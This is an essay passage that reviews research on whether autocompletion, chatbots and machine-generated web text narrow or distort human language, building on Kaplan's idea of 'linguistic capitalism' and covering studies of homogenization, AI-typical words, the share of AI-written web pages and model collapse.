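Autocompletion can change people's opinions, and the change can last at least briefly after the suggestions stop. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people took part in two experiments on writing with slanted autocompletion. In a survey after the task, those who had used the assistant had moved towards the views its suggestions favoured. Scientific American reports that this happened even to people who had used none of the suggested text, and that warning participants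 about the AI did not prevent it. These shifts in opinion make a lasting effect on language more plausible, but people can change their minds without changing how they write.

Some studies of chatbots have followed people for longer, and they bear mainly on Kaplan's later worry about atrophy. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. Using ChatGPT made students more creative but made their ideas more alike. When they worked without it on the seventh and thirtieth days, their creativity returned to its starting level, but their ideas remained more alike. This is evidence for a lasting loss of variety, at least in ideas, but not for a loss of ability.

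Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no such convergence. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half the students were allowed to use AI, and 70% of those did. Their essays were no more alike than the other students' essays, even though a detector attributed more of the text to AI. A week later everyone wrote another essay on the same subject without AI, and students who had been allowed to use it the first time scored 0.24 standard deviations higher. But one short session could hardly cause a skill to atrophy, and most of the AI users had asked it to explain things rather than write for them. The few who had mainly let it write got higher marks for their first essay but not for their second.

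Whether chatbots make texts more alike also depends on how people use them. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends an earlier experiment in which plot ideas from AI had made people's stories more similar. When the ideas came from ten different AI personas, the stories were as varied as stories people wrote without AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), rewards for originality also increased variety, apparently because people used less of the AI's text and edited more. People writing without AI still produced more varied work. Kaplan's customer who buys a persuasive letter has no such reward for originality, and may be happy to send the same letter as everyone else if it works.

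## What happens when text shaped by algorithms becomes the data for later suggestions?

Kaplan argues that text shaped by algorithms goes onto the web, where companies collect it as data for later suggestions. Over time, this could make a small effect of suggestions on writing larger or change its direction. Experiments on writing usually end when participants hand in their texts, so they don't usually measure this later change.

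### Spam, spun articles and a girl who is "enough"

Kaplan's secondary resources, the texts in which algorithms played an important part, differ a good deal in how much of the writing a machine did. Kaplan places spambots, which post advertising in bulk, at one extreme and Wikipedia articles that people wrote and bots then corrected and rearranged at the other. Machine translations, automatic summaries and articles that software fills in from a database fall in between. Such software might, for example, turn a table of football results into match reports. Text-spinning programs reword an existing article to include more of the terms people search for, so that it draws more visitors from search engines.

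Kaplan traces the first mass production of machine-made text to Google's success. Once a high place in the search results was worth money, people wrote programs that generated pages to trick Google's ranking. When Google changed its defences, they improved their programs in response. Kaplan calls this contest the first "linguistic war" on the internet. The market in words gave outsiders a reason to fill the web with such text while Google was using the web to learn how people write.

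Machine translation shows how an algorithm's bias gets into a text. In early December 2014, Google Translate turned the French sentence "Cette fille est jolie" ("This girl is pretty") into the Italian "Questa ragazza è abbastanza" ("This girl is enough"). Kaplan and Kianfar (2015) explain in *Il pleut des chats et des chiens* that Google translated from French to Italian by way of English. "Pretty" can mean either "attractive" or "fairly", and the software chose an Italian word for the second meaning. The article's title is a similar mistranslation, a word-for-word French version of "it's raining cats and dogs".

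If a website owner published that translation unchecked, it would join the Italian text from which other software learns. One bad sentence among billions would hardly matter, but a translation program makes the same mistake for everyone who enters the same text, so its errors can accumulate more than individual writers' slips do. The case is good evidence that an ambiguity in English can produce strange Italian, but not that any Italians started to talk that way.

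### A loop with three greetings

In an invented example, 50% of writers begin their emails with "Hello", 30% with "Dear" and 20% with "Greetings". The software suggests "Hello", the most common greeting, and 30% of the writers who would have used another greeting accept it. "Hello" rises to 65%, while "Dear" falls to 21% and "Greetings" to 14%.

The second round depends on people's habits. If they keep using the greetings they chose with suggestions in the first round, even when writing without help, the second round starts from 65, 21 and 14%, and the same rate of acceptance brings the shares to 75.5, 14.7 and 9.8%. After ten rounds, almost 99% of writers would use "Hello". If the suggestions do not change people's habits, every round starts from 50, 30 and 20% and ends at 65, 21 and 14%, however often the company retrains its software.

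Retraining makes no difference in either case, because "Hello" already ranked first. Altered data matter when they change which suggestion ranks first. Suppose that for every 100 emails from people, the company's data also contain 60 from spambots, all beginning with "Greetings". The software now counts 50 emails with "Hello", 30 with "Dear" and 80 with "Greetings", so it suggests "Greetings". If 30% of the people who would have written "Hello" or "Dear" accept the suggestion, the shares among human writers become 35% "Hello", 21% "Dear" and 44% "Greetings".

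At the start, two writers picked at random had a 38% chance of using the same greeting. Suggesting "Hello" raised this to 49%, but the suggestion that came from spam lowered it slightly, to 36%. There is therefore a tension in Kaplan's account, since the same software can narrow a language or promote a rare form.

Trott, in *Could language models change language?*, treats these as rival hypotheses. Language models might slow change by favouring the same likely words for everyone, or they might speed it up and take language to odd places. They might also have no noticeable effect, for instance because companies keep retraining them on new expressions people invent. The first two can be reconciled, since a language could become both stranger and more uniform. In the spam example, if habits carry over and the software keeps suggesting "Greetings", that greeting's share rises to about 61% in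 the next round, and writers become more alike again by adopting a greeting that a machine made popular.

### How much of the web is secondary?

Kaplan gave no figure in 2014 for the proportion of secondary resources. Several estimates now exist for text that AI wrote or edited. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026. They took 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the human text that detectors wrongly flag and the AI text they miss. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

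Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They counted the pages that a single detector flagged and did not correct for its errors, which probably explains much of the gap. They found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center, where they work, warns that these are not a random subset of the web. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used a different method and reached a similar figure, finding that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of the websites newly published by mid-2025.

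New pages matter most to Kaplan's argument because software has to learn new expressions from them. But a page count is only a rough guide to what a model learns. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. A company that trained its models mainly on well-connected sites would take in less AI text than one that used every site it could reach.

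Kaplan asked for software that could recognize "algorithmic dialects", and AI detectors are a version of it. He thought the task would be hard for a program, but detectors are now good enough for estimates like these, at least for text that a model wrote from scratch. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), text that AI has only edited lacks a consistent statistical signature. Today's equivalents of Kaplan's bot-edited Wikipedia article are therefore the hardest secondary resources to filter out.

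### From "delve" in abstracts to "delve" in speech

Large language models use certain words unusually often, and those words have spread. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for them in 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024, using a method similar to the one epidemiologists use to estimate excess deaths. If earlier trends suggest that 20% of abstracts should contain at least one word from a certain list, and 33% do, then AI was probably used in at least 13% of all abstracts. The estimate is a minimum because it misses AI-assisted abstracts that contain none of the words. Tali Otmani (2026) reports in *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur* that the result for 2024 was at least 13.5%, and as much as 40% in some groups of papers. Vocabulary changed more than it had with Covid-19, which mostly brought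 in nouns for new things. The words associated with AI were largely verbs and adjectives of style, such as "delves".

Few scientists wrote "delves" before 2023, so a pull towards average human usage doesn't easily explain its spread. The spread seems to fit the other half of Kaplan's argument better, that an algorithm's own biases enter the language.

On the web, the preferences have also shifted from year to year. Bestvater and colleagues counted about 12 uses of AI-typical words such as "tapestry" and "pivotal" per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023, and about 26 a year later. The figure was still about 26 in early 2026, although the share of AI text had kept rising. Em dashes were slightly rarer in late 2024 than in early 2023, and then more than doubled. Perhaps newer models write differently, or people have learned to delete the best-known signs of AI text. Either way, a dialect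 whose features change every couple of years could not easily develop into a language.

All these counts mix what people write with what machines write for them, so speech is a better place to look for a change in people's own usage. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin examined transcripts of several hundred thousand academic talks on YouTube, and later of podcast episodes. After the release of ChatGPT, speakers used words such as "delve" and "meticulous" more often than expected from earlier trends. A lecturer may be reading from a script that ChatGPT helped to write, but that is less likely in a podcast conversation. The transcripts don't show where a speaker picked up a word. Some speakers may have got "delve" from a colleague instead of a chatbot, which would fit Kaplan's prediction even better, because a word that passes from person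 to person has begun to enter the language.

This is the best evidence so far for the habit that the greeting example requires, but it is modest. A few dozen words have become more frequent among people who give talks and make podcasts, mostly in English. Researchers may also find later changes harder to track. In 2024 Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a widely used collection of word frequencies in some 40 languages, because text from generative AI had polluted its sources. She had been able to manage ordinary spam, which was often easy to identify. Access to data from Twitter and Reddit had also become expensive or impossible. The collection's data end in 2021, so researchers can use it to study how people wrote before ChatGPT but not how their writing has changed since.

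### Training on model output

Contaminated data can affect the models even if nobody's speech changes. Suppose one writer in 1,000 uses a certain greeting, and a model that has learned this frequency produces 500 emails. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the greeting. In that case, a second model that learns only from those emails would never produce it, and neither would any model trained on the second one's output.

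Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. They called the result model collapse. Rare material disappeared first. Later generations also produced nonsense, such as a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours that continued a passage about medieval building. The experiment thus produced both effects that Kaplan's account combines, narrowing and odd new forms. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in every round.

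Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) wrote the main reply to this work. Tali Otmani cites them for the vicious circle in which models degrade, which they did observe when each generation's output replaced the earlier data. But they mainly showed that the errors stop growing if the new text is added to the earlier data, including the human text. This is closer to how the web works, since publishing a new page with ChatGPT doesn't remove the older ones.

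The reply is convincing about collapse but less helpful with Kaplan's worry, which was about changes in living languages. An archive of human text from before 2022 preserves old and rare expressions, but it can't teach a model the slang of 2026. A company needs recent text for that, and recent text has the highest share of AI writing. This also complicates Trott's suggestion that frequent retraining would let models keep up with people, because a retrained model also learns from text written by other models.

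### A new stage of grammatization?

Kaplan's question about a pidgin or a creole concerns odd new forms rather than greater regularity, which would only make a language a narrower version of itself. A pidgin draws on more than one source, and Kaplan imagined one whose words and syntax would reflect both what machines could handle and what words cost. Nothing observed so far comes close. A creole has its own grammar, whereas the AI-typical features on the web are the frequent use of certain words and punctuation marks, and the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y".

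Vadde, who applied Kaplan's passage to large language models, does not claim that any of this has happened. She wants linguists and literary scholars to study it together, in what she calls "a computational return to philology".

Fremineur (2023) examines Kaplan's other comparison, with grammatization, more closely in *Résister à l'idée du déclin du langage*, a philosophy thesis on the fear that language is in decline. She explains that Sylvain Auroux described three technological revolutions in language. The first was writing, the second was grammatization, and the third, only beginning when he wrote in the 1990s, was the mechanization of language by computers. Auroux regarded the grammars and dictionaries of the second revolution as technical tools, and he thought the study of language grew out of them, whereas the usual view is that they grew out of the study of language. Kaplan's new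 stage of grammatization is thus closer to Auroux's third revolution than to his second. Auroux also expected dictionaries and grammars to adapt to the needs of automatic processing, but he did not see this as decline. Kaplan is more worried because private companies are the ones equipping language with tools.

Fremineur accepts that the companies Kaplan discusses would benefit from standardized language, but she finds his claim that they can change a language much weaker. Grammars and dictionaries did not reshape everyday French by themselves. Following the historian Renée Balibar, she points to the schools, officials and central state that made people learn the national language, and asks what plays that role for autocompletion. The writing for which Google made suggestions was already standardized, since people have long typed searches as strings of keywords and filled business letters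 with set phrases. She also doubts that the companies were consciously pursuing such a change.

The doubt about intentions does little to weaken the 2014 version of Kaplan's argument, which doesn't depend on them. It applies more to his first article, in *Le Monde diplomatique*, which Fremineur quotes. Kaplan wrote there that the winners would be able to "infléchir la langue" (bend the language), and he had no doubt that language would soon be transformed. That article did not mention machine-made text. Kaplan added it in 2014, and his prediction became more complicated and more cautious.

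Her point about institutions is more serious, but chatbots have weakened it. About half of US adults now use them, 24% daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues, and for far more than searches and business letters. Still, nobody has to pass an exam in the kind of English ChatGPT writes. Fremineur suggests instead studying people who write for websites and choose their words to suit search engines. They have adapted their language to an algorithm knowingly and for money, without needing any suggestions on their screens.

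### Loss of variety, and whose variety

Aurora, whose claim of a "radical reduction" of language rests partly on a shortened quotation from Kaplan, also cites other evidence. He divides the process into simplification, standardization and anticipation. For anticipation he cites the captions that Arnold and colleagues collected, and for simplification he cites research on machine translation. In one of those studies, also described in Schneider's *Multilingualism and AI* (2022), human translators rendered the English "picture" as the Spanish "imagen" or its plural about 80% of the time, while machine translation did so nearly always. Machine translation can therefore narrow a vocabulary as well as produce an "abbastanza".

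But poorer translations don't show that the language itself is poorer, and newer models fit the pattern less well. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* reports that lexical diversity was two standard deviations higher in its AI-generated documents than in the human ones. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites became more alike in meaning as AI text increased, but they found no statistically significant loss of stylistic diversity. Aurora also connects his thesis with the expected death of about half the world's 7,000 languages. This decline isn't evidence of what algorithms do, because speakers were abandoning minority languages for dominant ones long before Google existed.

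Schneider, a linguist who does not cite Kaplan, describes a loop that depends less on wording. Companies treat the text they can collect as normal language, although much of it comes from particular groups. For example, young, academically educated men wrote a large share of English Wikipedia. She argues that technology companies, unlike nation states that used schools to teach a correct standard, have no wish to teach anyone to speak correctly. They only want products that work and make money, but whatever is frequent in their data still becomes the norm. She also cites findings that model-generated text in other languages can take on English grammatical structures, a more general form of what happened to Kaplan and Kianfar's Italian sentence.

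In her account, the feedback works through people's choice of language. She interviewed six Turkish speakers in Germany who often spoke to their voice assistants in English, partly because the assistants worked better that way. One found Siri's Turkish unnatural. Each request in English gives the company more English data, which it can use to improve the English version further, while the Turkish version gains less. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is. But the loop would give people fewer occasions to use Turkish without changing the language itself, and it can occur without odd phrases or suggestions.
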